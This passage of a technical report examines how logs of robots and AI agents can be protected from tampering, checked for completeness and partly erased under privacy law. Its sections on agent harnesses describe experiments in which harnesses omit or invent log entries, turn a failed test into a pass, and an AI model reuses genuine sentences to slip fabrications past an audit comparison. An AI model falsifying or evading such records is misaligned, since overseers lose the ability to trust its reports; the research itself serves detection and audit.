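Publishing a log also reduces privacy. Some customers of DigiCert, another certificate authority, used to keep certificates out of the logs because the names of their sites were confidential. Since June 2026 DigiCert has logged every new public certificate, and it tells those customers to use private certificates instead. A household agent's log could hardly be public in this way, so Mih proposes publishing only the checkpoints.

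### Who has to be honest

Merkle trees with witnesses are one of several ways to protect a log from its custodian, and all of them depend on the honesty or competence of someone other than the custodian.

| Method | Effect on later changes | Who or what a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Prevents overwriting, but not loss of the disc | Whoever holds the disc, and the maker of the device |
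| Secure hardware | Makes changes difficult | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to whoever has it in hand |
| Outside timestamp | Reveals changes to the stamped record | The timestamping service |
| Public ledger | Reveals changes to the registered record | Most of the computers that run the ledger |
| Witnessed log | Reveals changes and removals up to the last checkpoint | Enough of the witnesses |

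Write-once storage is the simplest method. Cliff Stoll, who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer so that nobody could erase the record over the network. Someone in the room could still have destroyed the printout. Many commercial write-once products are ordinary disks with software that blocks overwriting, so an administrator with full access may be able to bypass that software.

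Secure hardware is most useful when the log's owner is the person under suspicion, because it can keep the signing key from her. But she has the device and can take as long as she likes to attack it. Crosby and Wallach prefer to make the operator prove that the log is intact, which rests on simpler assumptions.

A timestamping service receives a hash and returns a signed statement of when it arrived. The statement proves that the record existed by that time, but not that it was the only version. An owner could have two conflicting accounts of an accident stamped on the same day and later produce whichever suited her, and its stamp would be genuine. A witness, which checks each checkpoint against the previous one, would refuse to sign the second account if it didn't extend the first. Mih therefore distinguishes a witness from a service that only records the time.

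A public ledger, such as a blockchain, spreads the timestamping among many computers, so no single company can backdate an entry. Its timestamp shows when the ledger accepted the hash, which may be well after the event. Brömme warns that the order of entries may also reflect fees and delays instead of the order of events. For most logs, a few independent witnesses would probably provide as much protection with a simpler system.

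### What a successful check proves

Crosby and Wallach state the guarantee precisely: if two checkpoints pass a consistency proof, and someone proves that an entry is, say, number 200 under the older checkpoint, then nobody can prove that a different entry is number 200 under the newer one. This holds only if someone has kept the older checkpoint, someone asks for the proofs, and the hash function is sound.

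The guarantee does not cover whether entry 200 was true when the machine wrote it. Mih calls an intact log of false entries "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system, which combines signatures, outside timestamps and a Merkle log, rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. But according to the paper, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. These methods also cannot reveal an event that the machine never recorded.

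Testing whether an entry is true requires evidence from another source. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) proposes that after a crash, nearby cars record their own sensor readings and a separate group of cars verify and jointly sign the combined record. If one car reported its speed as 20 mph but three others had measured it as higher, an investigator would have reason to doubt the first car's report. The scheme was untested, and on an empty road it would provide only the crashed car's own data.

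A checkpoint can't restore a lost entry either. The lawyer who holds C3 can show that the woman's log has changed since 09:17, but he can't tell from the checkpoint's 32 bytes which of the three entries she rewrote or what it originally contained. He can find that out only if somebody kept a copy of the entries.

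## Completeness: the action logs of robots and AI agents

A log can pass every test for tampering and still lack an important event because the machine never recorded it. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the machine wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. Researchers who staged robot accidents to test a new recorder found gaps almost immediately. The problem is harder for AI agents, because the program that carries out an agent's actions usually also writes the only full record of them.

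### A flight recorder for robots

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the machine's internal state. They argued that investigators would need this "ethical black box" to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* describes the proposal as a legal requirement for all robots and some AI systems.

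The proposal's supporters worry most about social robots, such as those that help elderly people live at home. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, point out that accidents are much more likely with social robots than with industrial robots, because social robots move among people while industrial robots work inside safety cages.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out a first draft of a standard for the recorder. Under the draft, the recorder must store the robot's name and maker and the contact details of a responsible person. It then adds entries about the robot's operation, overwriting the oldest when its memory is full. An entry can include a motor's target and actual positions, touch readings, sound, camera images, and a code for each decision with the reason for it.

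But all of those are optional. An entry must contain only dates, times, a size count and a checksum, so a recorder could meet the draft while storing nothing that would help an investigator. The draft presumably leaves the choice open because robots have such different sensors. The checksum would catch accidental damage, but it isn't cryptographic, so anyone who edited an entry could compute a new one to match. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and its format. It doesn't specify who may read or delete the record.

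### Three staged accidents

RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft, tested the recorder in mock accidents. Volunteers played the witnesses, and investigators who knew nothing about the script questioned them and examined the data.

*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) outlines a mock investigation of a robot accident. A neighbour finds an 85-year-old woman collapsed in her flat with bruises on her legs, while her care robot wanders about without having called for help. To find out whether the robot knocked her over and why it raised no alarm, the researchers expected to need its video, voice recordings, readings from sensors around the home and the robot's own estimate of her condition. Recording all of this in a one-bedroom flat would capture much of the owner's private life.

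According to RoboTIPS (2025), the investigators of the care-robot accident staged in July 2022 correctly worked out the robot's part in it. The second exercise, in June 2023, concerned a girl who had become too attached to a robot dog. In the script, a software virus was partly to blame for the dog's misbehaviour, which the investigators traced using testimony and the recorder. These are short reports from the people who proposed the recorder, and they don't separate the recorder's contribution from the witnesses'.

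An exercise in February 2024 is more informative because part of the recording failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb et al., 2024) describes a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then goes back to work alone, and a box falls on his face and knocks him out. He says the exoskeleton had stopped responding.

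The recorder stored 12 values once a second. Six were readings from the sensors on Paul's muscles and the commands based on those readings, and six were the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. When Paul fell, every value dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, which was the failure the organisers had planned.

The investigators couldn't determine whether Paul pushed Mike during the scuffle. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggests that he didn't. But a fault that day had kept the muscle readings out of the record, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion. The log could also have missed a quick shove, since its readings were a second apart.

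Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but their later discussion with the investigators revealed that a broken recorder could also produce a row of zeros. They recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing only that the robot is switched on and working. If the readings fell to zero while the heartbeat continued, an investigator would have reason to suspect the recorder or its sensors instead of the robot.

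The investigators wished they had looked at the data before interviewing anyone, because they would have asked better questions. They also saw a risk in doing so, because a data log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

### Who writes an agent's log

An AI agent's log can contain much more than an exoskeleton's, and it covers events in several places. In the household example, the woman types an instruction, a company's model chooses a tool and an address, and a mail service delivers the file. The harness records all of this. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that runs the agent. Three keep an append-only log, but the same software writes it. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts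 and gave the remaining framework partial credit.

Other parties may still have copies of some of the contents.

| Part of the log | Where it comes from | Who else may have a copy, and can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user | The model company, which receives it as part of the request |
| What the model saw, such as earlier messages and files | The harness, which assembles it | The model company |
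| Tool call with its arguments, such as a recipient | The model | The model company |
| Result | The tool or outside service | The outside service; the model company too, if the harness sends the result back to the model |
| Approval | The user's click, as the harness registers it | Often nobody |

The operator usually has access to the harness's own record, so she can delete any of these parts from it. If she runs the model on her own computer, no model company has a copy.

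A tool call can also change before it reaches the tool. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore records separately the action the model proposed, the command that ran and what the command changed. If the model proposed the lawyer's address and a bug in the harness substituted another, the recorded proposal and command would differ. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model companies may forbid customers to log it. Other researchers regard that reasoning as some of the best evidence of an agent's intent.

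The approval is the hardest of these parts to confirm from outside. The model company's copy could show which address the model proposed, and the mail service's could show where the file went. But there may be no record of the woman's click outside her computer. If the harness failed to record it, or recorded a click that never happened, there might be nothing else to check the log against. Yet this entry would help most in deciding whether she or the agent made the mistake.

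The outside copies also expire. Under the standard 30-day retention periods for business customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's copy of a session and the copy on the user's disk are deleted at about the same time, unless somebody changes the settings. If the woman's agent worked on the same terms, and the person described in the misdirected file learned of the mistake five weeks later, both copies would be gone.

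### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Completeness matters most when somebody makes a claim about everything an agent did. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes the example of a firm that states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. To make this checkable, an auditor first has to fix the exact policy, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them. The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

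- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action, and each action followed the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

Zhao's worked case, made up for teaching, narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires each email to have a grant, a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand for that recipient and file. An authorization server issues and logs the grants. All external email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs deliveries. The agent keeps its own log.

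| Email | Agent's log | Server's log of grants | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A person approved this recipient and file before sending | Delivered, with the same file | Followed the policy |
| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the chat window, but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no grant | Lost when the firm moved its storage | Delivered | Undecidable |
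| A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the firm's claim about March. Somebody apparently clicked to confirm the email, but the policy requires a grant, and the only evidence of the click is in a log written by the agent's own software. Even a grant wouldn't show whether the person who approved the email understood what the agent was about to send.

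No surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, but the auditor can't treat it as a violation because the lost part of the server's log might have contained one. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but it records only three emails and the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A record of which program connected to the gateway could settle the question.

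### Two histories with the same log

The fourth email was discovered only because the gateway kept a separate log. Zhao proves that without such a record, the auditor could never have concluded "supported", however well the firm protected its own log.

The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and leaves *c* out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the auditor can avoid error only by answering "undecidable".

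Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by an outsider don't help, because they protect only the entries that the agent submitted, and it never submitted *c*. The agent can sign the two entries in either history. By contrast, a single email that broke the policy can contradict the claim, provided the log of grants is complete for the period in which someone could have approved the email.

The proof assumes that the firm's agent team doesn't invent actions, though it may leave some out, and that the independent records are accurate and outside that team's control. In the worked case, the firm's identity team supplies the server's log and its IT department supplies the gateway's. An internal auditor may accept this, but somebody suing the firm would have less reason to, since the firm supplied all three logs.

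A second log also has to cover every route. If the agent sent a document through a chat service, the mail gateway would not record it. A firm can therefore support a claim such as "every external action is logged" only if it knows every way the agent can act on the outside world.

### A false log with a valid hash chain

Dai and colleagues tested the same point on working software. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a program that runs a coding agent, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 logs, because it could detect only changes made after aider wrote the records, and nobody had made any. The researchers detected all 28 false logs using a separate log they kept outside aider.

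They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but its log records neither the reply nor the rejection. The log also omits calls whose arguments SWE-agent rejects. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing tool calls for these reasons. The missing calls never ran, so the log may still be a fair list of what the agent did to the outside world. But an investigator who used it to find out what the model had tried to do would get the wrong answer and see no sign that calls were missing.

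Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. The researchers found 33 logs that would mislead a reader among 365 they hadn't altered, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. They tested only five harnesses on short programming tasks, so that share isn't a reliable estimate for agents in general.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for having another record to check it against. Three AI models correctly named the fault that an agent had been working on in 74 to 91 percent of runs, but they were much worse at detecting altered logs. One flagged 49 percent of altered logs and 5 percent of untouched ones. Another flagged 85 percent of altered logs, but also 42 percent of untouched ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37 percent of altered logs and 10 percent of untouched ones.

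Missing replies were especially hard to spot. The model that raised the fewest false alarms in the earlier test flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest logs from the same program. A more capable model would probably notice more inconsistencies, but a cleanly removed reply may not leave any.

### Keeping a second record

The outside log in these experiments recorded events at two points that the harness couldn't bypass. It stored every request and reply at the harness's connection to the model, and every program started and file changed on the computer the agent worked on. The researchers then compared this log with the harness's own. An entry found only in the outside log was an omission, and an entry found only in the harness's log was an invention or a rewrite.

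In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for the comparison before making the logs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. One of the two misses involved the result of an agent's last tool call. The harness did not need to send that result back to the model, so it never crossed the connection that the outside log records.

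Recording only the model's traffic would not have been enough. In another experiment, a modified harness changed a failed software test to a pass before showing the result to the model, so the false result appeared in both the harness's log and the outside copy of the model's messages. The researchers caught the change because they had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which indicated failure. They detected all 11 cases in which the harness changed a failure to a pass.

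An AI model that knew the rules tried to get fabrications past the comparison. It never succeeded with newly written text, but it succeeded all 35 times it reused a genuine sentence from the same log. A small change to the rules stopped this in a second round but caused some false alarms.

According to Brömme, AI agents have shown some ability to falsify records within their reach, which is another reason to keep the second record somewhere else.

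These results depend on whoever runs the outside log being honest. That is a reasonable assumption for a company checking its own agents, but in the household case the woman runs the computer and may be the person under suspicion. If she also ran the outside log, she could change both logs. The model company's copy would then be the best check on her. Dai and colleagues retrieved one company's copies of all 708 model calls in a set of runs, and every one matched their outside log exactly.

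The same copy limits the owner's power to erase records, even when she has a good reason, such as protecting the people who write to her. Each additional independent record makes it harder for an owner to hide an event, but also harder for her to delete private information unrelated to any accident.

### What the prototypes recorded

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from an agent's evidence to its actions. Two prototypes from 2026 show that protecting a log is much easier than making sure it is complete.

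Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and checkpoints on a public blockchain. Each event took 512 bytes and a median of 48 microseconds to record, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for a plain log. At the fees they assumed, publishing the checkpoints on a cheap blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

The full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering in tests on a log of 10,000 artificial events. The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event, and only the outside checkpoints exposed conflicting versions of a log.

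The recorder also made the log easier to search. In one made-up incident, a plain text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only the relevant one. This could matter as much as tamper evidence to an investigator with thousands of entries to read.

But the design explicitly doesn't aim at completeness, and an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. The researchers suggest that secure hardware could one day prove that the program through which an agent reaches its tools is an unmodified copy of a published version. That would make it harder for an operator to switch off the recording unnoticed, although someone might still break the hardware's protection.

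Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured the completeness of the NovaFabric system's records. The system recorded every expected call to a model or to a tool connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools. But it captured only about 65 percent of the full list of evidence that ten test scenarios should have produced. The rest belonged to types of event that it doesn't yet record.

That measurement was possible because the list existed before the test. After a real accident, there may be no such list, and an investigator who saw a full set of model and tool calls could easily assume the log was complete.

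NovaFabric can also rerun a recorded session using the model's stored replies, which could help an investigator see how one step led to another. In ten scenarios it never had to call a live model, but only two of ten tool-using runs finished, because the system couldn't yet substitute stored replies from the tools.

### What the draft standards would require

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has two drafts on its site about agents' logs. Neither is a finished standard.

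*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs. Each entry would have to record the agent's identity and version, the session, the time, the type of action and the outcome. It would also contain a hash of the previous entry. This is one person's proposal, and the IETF hasn't endorsed it. The March 2026 version was set to expire on September 29, 2026.

To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the contents. In the household case, the log would show that the agent called the mail tool at 09:16 but not which address it used. Someone who had the original inputs from another source could confirm that they matched the hash. Without them, the log would not help anyone find out where the file went. An optional field can record that a person overrode the agent, but the format's seven action types do not include a person's approval.

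The other document, *AI Identity Management System*, is also a work in progress, but it has more standing because it comes from an IETF working group. According to Zhao, the September 2026 version requires tamper-evident audit records and doesn't count a confirmation in an agent's own interface as authorization unless the confirmation is linked to a grant from the authorization server. That would address the weakness in the household log, where the only evidence of an approval is the harness's own entry.

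Its minimum list of fields includes the action the agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. In the household case, the woman wanted the file sent and only the address was wrong, so a log could meet the minimum and still leave out the mistake. Zhao recommends adding these details and tying each approval to them. A person could still approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once, which may be safer than approving every email separately without reading it.

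Zhao also wants each deployment to name a second writer, such as a mail gateway, for every type of action with serious consequences, and to compare the two records routinely. The second record should keep only the fields needed to check the policy, with limits on who can read it and for how long. For an email, those fields might be the time, the sender, the recipient, the grant and a hash of the attachment. Such a record could show that the woman's agent sent the file to the wrong person, but it would not give the gateway's operator a lasting copy of the file.

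## Deleting or correcting an entry while keeping proof that it existed

Several designs let someone correct or delete the contents of a log entry while keeping proof that the entry existed. They differ in how much they actually delete. American truck drivers already use one that deletes nothing.

### The trucker's edit

US law limits how long truckers may drive without rest. An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to the truck's engine and records when the driver is driving, on duty but not driving, or off duty. These records often contain innocent mistakes. For example, when a truck has stood still for five minutes, the ELD prompts the driver to confirm her status, and if she doesn't respond within a minute, it switches her to "on duty, not driving". If she has gone to lunch, the ELD records her break as work.

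eCFR's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2026), from the US government's online code of regulations, lets her correct this on the following terms:

- The driver may edit entries, add missing information and annotate. Every change needs an annotation.
- Her employer may propose edits, but only after she has submitted her records. A proposed edit takes effect only if she confirms it and certifies the record again. The employer may not coerce her into a false certification.
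- An edit must not overwrite the original entry. The employer must not alter or erase the original information, or let anyone else do so.
- Nobody may shorten driving time that the ELD recorded automatically or move it to another driver. There are two exceptions: assigning driving time recorded when no driver had logged in, and correcting a mix-up between two drivers who share a truck.
- Nobody may edit the entries for logins, engine starts and stops, or malfunctions, or the hourly entries that the ELD makes while the truck is moving.

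If the driver changes her lunch hour to "off duty", the ELD marks the old entry "inactive-changed" and adds a new one marked "active", with a code showing that the driver made it. If she refuses her employer's proposed edit, it stays in the record as "inactive-change rejected", so an inspector can see what the employer wanted. The US truck-safety regulator confirms that drivers can see the originals too, but their right of access lasts only the six months that the employer must keep the records (FMCSA, 2017).

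These rules bind people who use the ELD as intended but protect much less against someone who alters the stored file. The ELD numbers its entries consecutively and gives each one a check value, but it computes that value by adding up the characters and applying a published formula, with no secret key. The sum also stays the same when characters are reordered, as when 09:15 is changed to 09:51.

The rules also depend on trustworthy devices, and manufacturers certify their own. The FMCSA removed 133 ELDs from its registry in November 2026 in a fraud crackdown (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Cracking down on fraud*). False duty records were the second most common driver violation in 2025, with 58,382 citations (Land Line, 2026), though a driver can also falsify a record by choosing the wrong status, without touching the device's software. *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*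 (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that difference for companies cited for tampering, but companies that falsify logs may well neglect safety in other ways too.

Keeping the original entry suits a duty record, because a driver who corrects an honest mistake has little reason to hide the mistake, but it doesn't help someone who wants the original erased.

### A tombstone in the chain

Suppose the woman in the household example asks her agent to read her mail on May 12. One message is about a medical appointment, and that evening she deletes its entry from the log. A tombstone replaces the entry, which is a marker showing that an entry existed and when someone removed it.

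| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 10:02, instruction: "Read my new mail" | Unchanged |
| 42 | 10:03, message read: "Cardiology clinic: your appointment is on May 20 at 14:30" | 10:03, message read. Deleted May 12, 18:20, by the owner |
| 43 | 10:05, payment: electricity bill, $84 | Unchanged |

In the hash chain, X42 is the original entry and T42 is the tombstone:

```
Before                    After
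C41 = H(C40 ‖ X41)        C41 = H(C40 ‖ X41)
C42 = H(C41 ‖ X42)        C42 stays, but H(C41 ‖ T42) doesn't match it
C43 = H(C42 ‖ X43)        C43 = H(C42 ‖ X43)
```

The check on entry 42 now fails, so the checking program needs a rule to accept the old C42 when it finds a tombstone. Every later check passes, and a checkpoint an outsider took at C43 still matches. A reader can see that the agent read a message at 10:03 and that the woman deleted it that evening, but not who sent it or what it was about.

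Sharif's draft format for agent logs works similarly. Its tombstone keeps the entry's identifier, time and link to the previous entry, and adds the original type of action, the time of deletion and the reason. It also stores the original entry's hash so that a checking program can accept the break in the chain. The draft always sets the outcome to "success", so an investigator can't tell whether the deleted action failed or the system blocked it.

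More seriously, the chain doesn't protect the tombstone's text. C42 comes from the deleted message, so the woman could write almost anything in T42 and every later check would still pass. If she deleted the record of an approval after learning that her agent had sent a file to the wrong person, she could backdate the deletion to before she knew, or relabel the approval as "message read". Recording the deletion as a new entry at the end of the log fixes this, because the chain then covers it and the next checkpoint limits how far anyone can change its date.

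### Why a bare hash may not count as deletion

The old C42 is also a privacy problem. Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, anyone can guess the message, hash the guess and compare the result with C42. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possibilities, and a single modern graphics card can try more than a billion a second, so trying them all takes less than 10 seconds.

A message from a clinic may be just as easy to guess if only the department, date and time change from patient to patient. With 1,000 clinics, 40 departments, 365 dates and 32 appointment times a day, there are about 467 million possible messages. Someone who knew the clinics' wording could try them all in under half a second. A long personal letter would be far harder to guess, but the owner can't count on every deleted entry being long and unusual.

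The remedy is to hash the message together with a secret random value, often called a salt, and to keep both outside the log:

```
D42 = H(s42 ‖ message)
C42 = H(C41 ‖ "10:03, message read" ‖ D42)
```

The woman deletes the message by destroying both its text and s42. If s42 is 32 random bytes, a snoop would have to guess it as well as the message, which would take more than 10^60 years at a billion guesses a second. Each entry needs a different secret value. If the log stored s42 next to D42, the snoop would only have to guess the message.

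This version also fixes the chain, because D42 and C42 don't change and every check passes without a special rule for tombstones. The time and type of action are part of C42, so she can't change them afterwards.

But destroying the random value also destroys evidence. With a bare hash, an investigator who got the clinic's copy of the message could confirm that it was the one in the log, in the same way that a snoop could test a guess. Once s42 is gone, he can't. The owner wants that for a medical appointment, but for the address she approved before the file went astray, destroying the value would break the link between her log and the mail service's record.

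### Keeping the content apart and destroying its key

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder for AI agents stores the content of each event separately from the proof that it existed. The chain contains a short record of each event, with its number, the time, the name of the tool and a hash of the content. The recorder encrypts the content and stores it elsewhere, so someone can delete it without disturbing the chain. However, the hash is computed from the unencrypted content, and the design, as described, adds no secret random value. Someone might therefore still be able to recover short, predictable content by guessing it and checking the guess against the hash.

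The chain also can't show why content is missing, because a failed disk and a deliberate deletion leave the same record. This is another reason to log each deletion as a separate event.

Deleting a file from one disk doesn't remove it from backups. But if the recorder encrypts an entry before anyone copies it, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, even those on write-once discs, which can't be erased. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key.

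The recorder computes a key for each batch of entries from one master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. This lets an owner give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But deleting one entry's key doesn't erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key can compute the deleted key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that real erasure requires destroying the batch's key material or encrypting it afresh. By the same logic, the owner would also have to replace the master secret, because it can regenerate the batch key.

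In the main tests each batch held 100 events, so destroying a batch's key to delete one medical message would also make the other 99 entries unreadable unless the owner re-encrypted them first. Giving every entry an independent random key is simpler. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 megabytes, but the owner has to keep them all safe and make sure no backup holds the ones she destroys.

### Logs that a named party can rewrite

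A chameleon hash is a hash function with a secret key. Anyone can compute the hash, but the key holder can also replace an entry with a different one that has the same hash, so the chain stays valid.

In one version, the hash of an entry is g^(m + xr) modulo a large prime, where m is the entry written as a number, r is a random number and x is the secret key. Other people know g and g^x, so they can compute the hash but can't find x. In a toy example with x = 3, entry 5 and random number 4 give the exponent 5 + 3 × 4 = 17. To replace entry 5 with entry 2 without changing the hash, the key holder changes the random number to 5, because 2 + 3 × 5 is also 17.

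With this simple function, anyone who has both versions of the entry can work out the key, since (5 − 2) / (5 − 4) = 3, and could then rewrite the whole log. Practical designs need a more elaborate function that doesn't reveal the key.

Even a perfect chameleon hash is a poor fit for the household log. Whoever holds the key can remove an approval as well as a medical message, and no one can detect the change unless someone kept an old copy or the design forces the key holder to leave a marker. The woman shouldn't hold the key if she may be under suspicion, and the company that supplies the model may have its own interest in the outcome. It would be safer to split the key so that, for example, three of five independent parties must agree to a change, though this seems too complex for one household's email.

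| Design | What the owner can remove | What an investigator still learns | Whom or what to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELD edit | Nothing | The original, the correction and the stated reason | The device's maker, and anyone who can reach the stored file |
| Tombstone in place of the entry | The entry's text | That an entry was there; the rest is the deleter's word | Whoever writes the tombstone |
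| Content apart, bare hash in the log | The content | Time and type of action, and whether a guess or a copy is right | The custodian of the content, to delete every copy |
| Content apart, hash with a secret value | The content | Time and type of action | The same custodian, to destroy the secret value too |
| Destroyed key | The content, in every encrypted copy | Whatever the log leaves unencrypted | Everyone who has held the key, and the cipher |
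| Chameleon hash | Anything, if the key's holder agrees | Possibly nothing | The key's holder |

### What the European Data Protection Board says

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, examined most of these techniques for blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Blockchains have the same problem in a severe form, because many computers hold copies and no one can easily make them all delete an entry. The guidelines interpret the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to erasure with some exceptions. The final version makes very few changes to the April 2025 draft, according to *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* by the law firm Slaughter and May.

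The EDPB considers even a hash made with a secret key or salt to be personal data. Once the controller (the party responsible for the data) has destroyed the secret, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided the secret never leaked and the hash function remains secure. The EDPB considers a hash made without a secret generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain.

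Encrypted personal data is still personal data. Destroying the key makes the data unreadable until someone breaks the cipher, but it doesn't help if the key has already leaked. The EDPB warns that even the best encryption will eventually become obsolete if the blockchain lasts indefinitely.

Its third technique is a cryptographic commitment, a value that ties someone to a piece of data without revealing it. The chameleon formula works as a commitment if nobody knows x. Every possible entry then has some random number that would give the same result, so even unlimited computing power couldn't show which entry was the real one. The EDPB concludes that once the controller has deleted the data and the random number, nobody can recover or recognise the original.

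The EDPB requires controllers to plan for erasure and doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If someone asks for erasure, the controller must be able to anonymize what remains on the chain by deleting the data held elsewhere. The remaining entry, like a tombstone, then has no meaning of its own and serves only to verify the others. A controller who didn't plan for this may have to delete the whole blockchain. For corrections, a later entry that cancels the earlier one is sometimes enough, as in a trucker's log, but sometimes the controller must erase the error.

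The guidelines are unclear about hashes. One paragraph recommends a keyed hash or a commitment over other ways of putting personal data on a chain, but another advises against recording "hashed data" at all. The second probably refers to hashes made without a secret. Some respondents to the draft said it would "ban public blockchains". In its report on the consultation, EDPB (2026) listed this complaint among general opinions unrelated to the substance.

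A hash-chained log on one person's computer isn't a blockchain as the EDPB defines it, but the EDPB's reasoning about hashes still applies. Sharif states in a draft that tombstones remove all personal data from a record, but the tombstones keep a hash of the original made without a secret, so the claim looks wrong under that reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. The EDPB also says that event logs and other metadata can be personal data if they identify someone, so even the time and type of an action may need a deletion date.

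### What the marker gives away

Even a perfect deletion leaves a marker, which may reveal something. If the woman deletes a message every Monday at about nine, someone who knows her might guess that she has a weekly appointment she wants to keep private. A marker that gives the reason for a deletion can reveal even more.

Designers can reduce this by recording less. When a trucker uses the truck for personal trips, the ELD records its position to a tenth of a degree (about 11 kilometres from north to south) instead of a hundredth (about 1.1 kilometres). A household log could similarly keep the date of a private message but not the time. The entry number would still show the message's place in the sequence, but an investigator could no longer compare its exact time with the mail service's record.

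The marker may also make an innocent owner look guilty. How much it should count against her depends on how often innocent owners delete entries. Suppose every owner with something to hide deletes an entry on the day of an accident, and so does one innocent owner in a hundred. Finding a deletion then makes the odds that the owner is hiding something 100 times higher. If half of innocent owners delete an entry on any given day, the odds only double.

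Routine deletion therefore protects innocent people. If every agent destroyed the content of its entries after 30 days, a marker on an older entry would give no reason for suspicion. A deletion an hour after an accident would still stand out, as it should, because much of the reason for keeping a marker is to let others ask about such deletions.

If the woman in the case of the misdirected file deleted the content of her 09:15 approval, the marker's protected label would still show that the harness had recorded an approval one minute before the agent sent the file. The investigator wouldn't know which address she had approved, but the woman could no longer claim that the log had never contained an approval.

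## Legal duties to delete and legal duties to keep

The law requires people to delete some records and keep others, even when they would prefer not to. European privacy law contains the strongest duties to delete. Duties to keep come from several sources, including the EU's AI Act, industry-specific rules and, in the United States, the law on evidence in lawsuits. The two kinds of duty conflicted in 2025, when a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

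### The right to erasure

The GDPR applies to controllers, the parties who decide why and how to use personal data. Under Article 5, a controller may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the stated purpose requires, a principle called storage limitation. The GDPR sets no specific time limit, so each controller has to choose a retention period and be able to justify it. A carmaker that collects video to investigate crashes could probably justify keeping footage of a collision for years, but not footage of an uneventful drive.

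Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have personal data about them erased in certain circumstances. The right applies, for example, when the controller no longer needs the data, relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn, or never had a lawful reason to hold the data. The controller normally has a month to respond. The right doesn't depend on owning anything, so a cyclist filmed by a passing car can use it against the carmaker.

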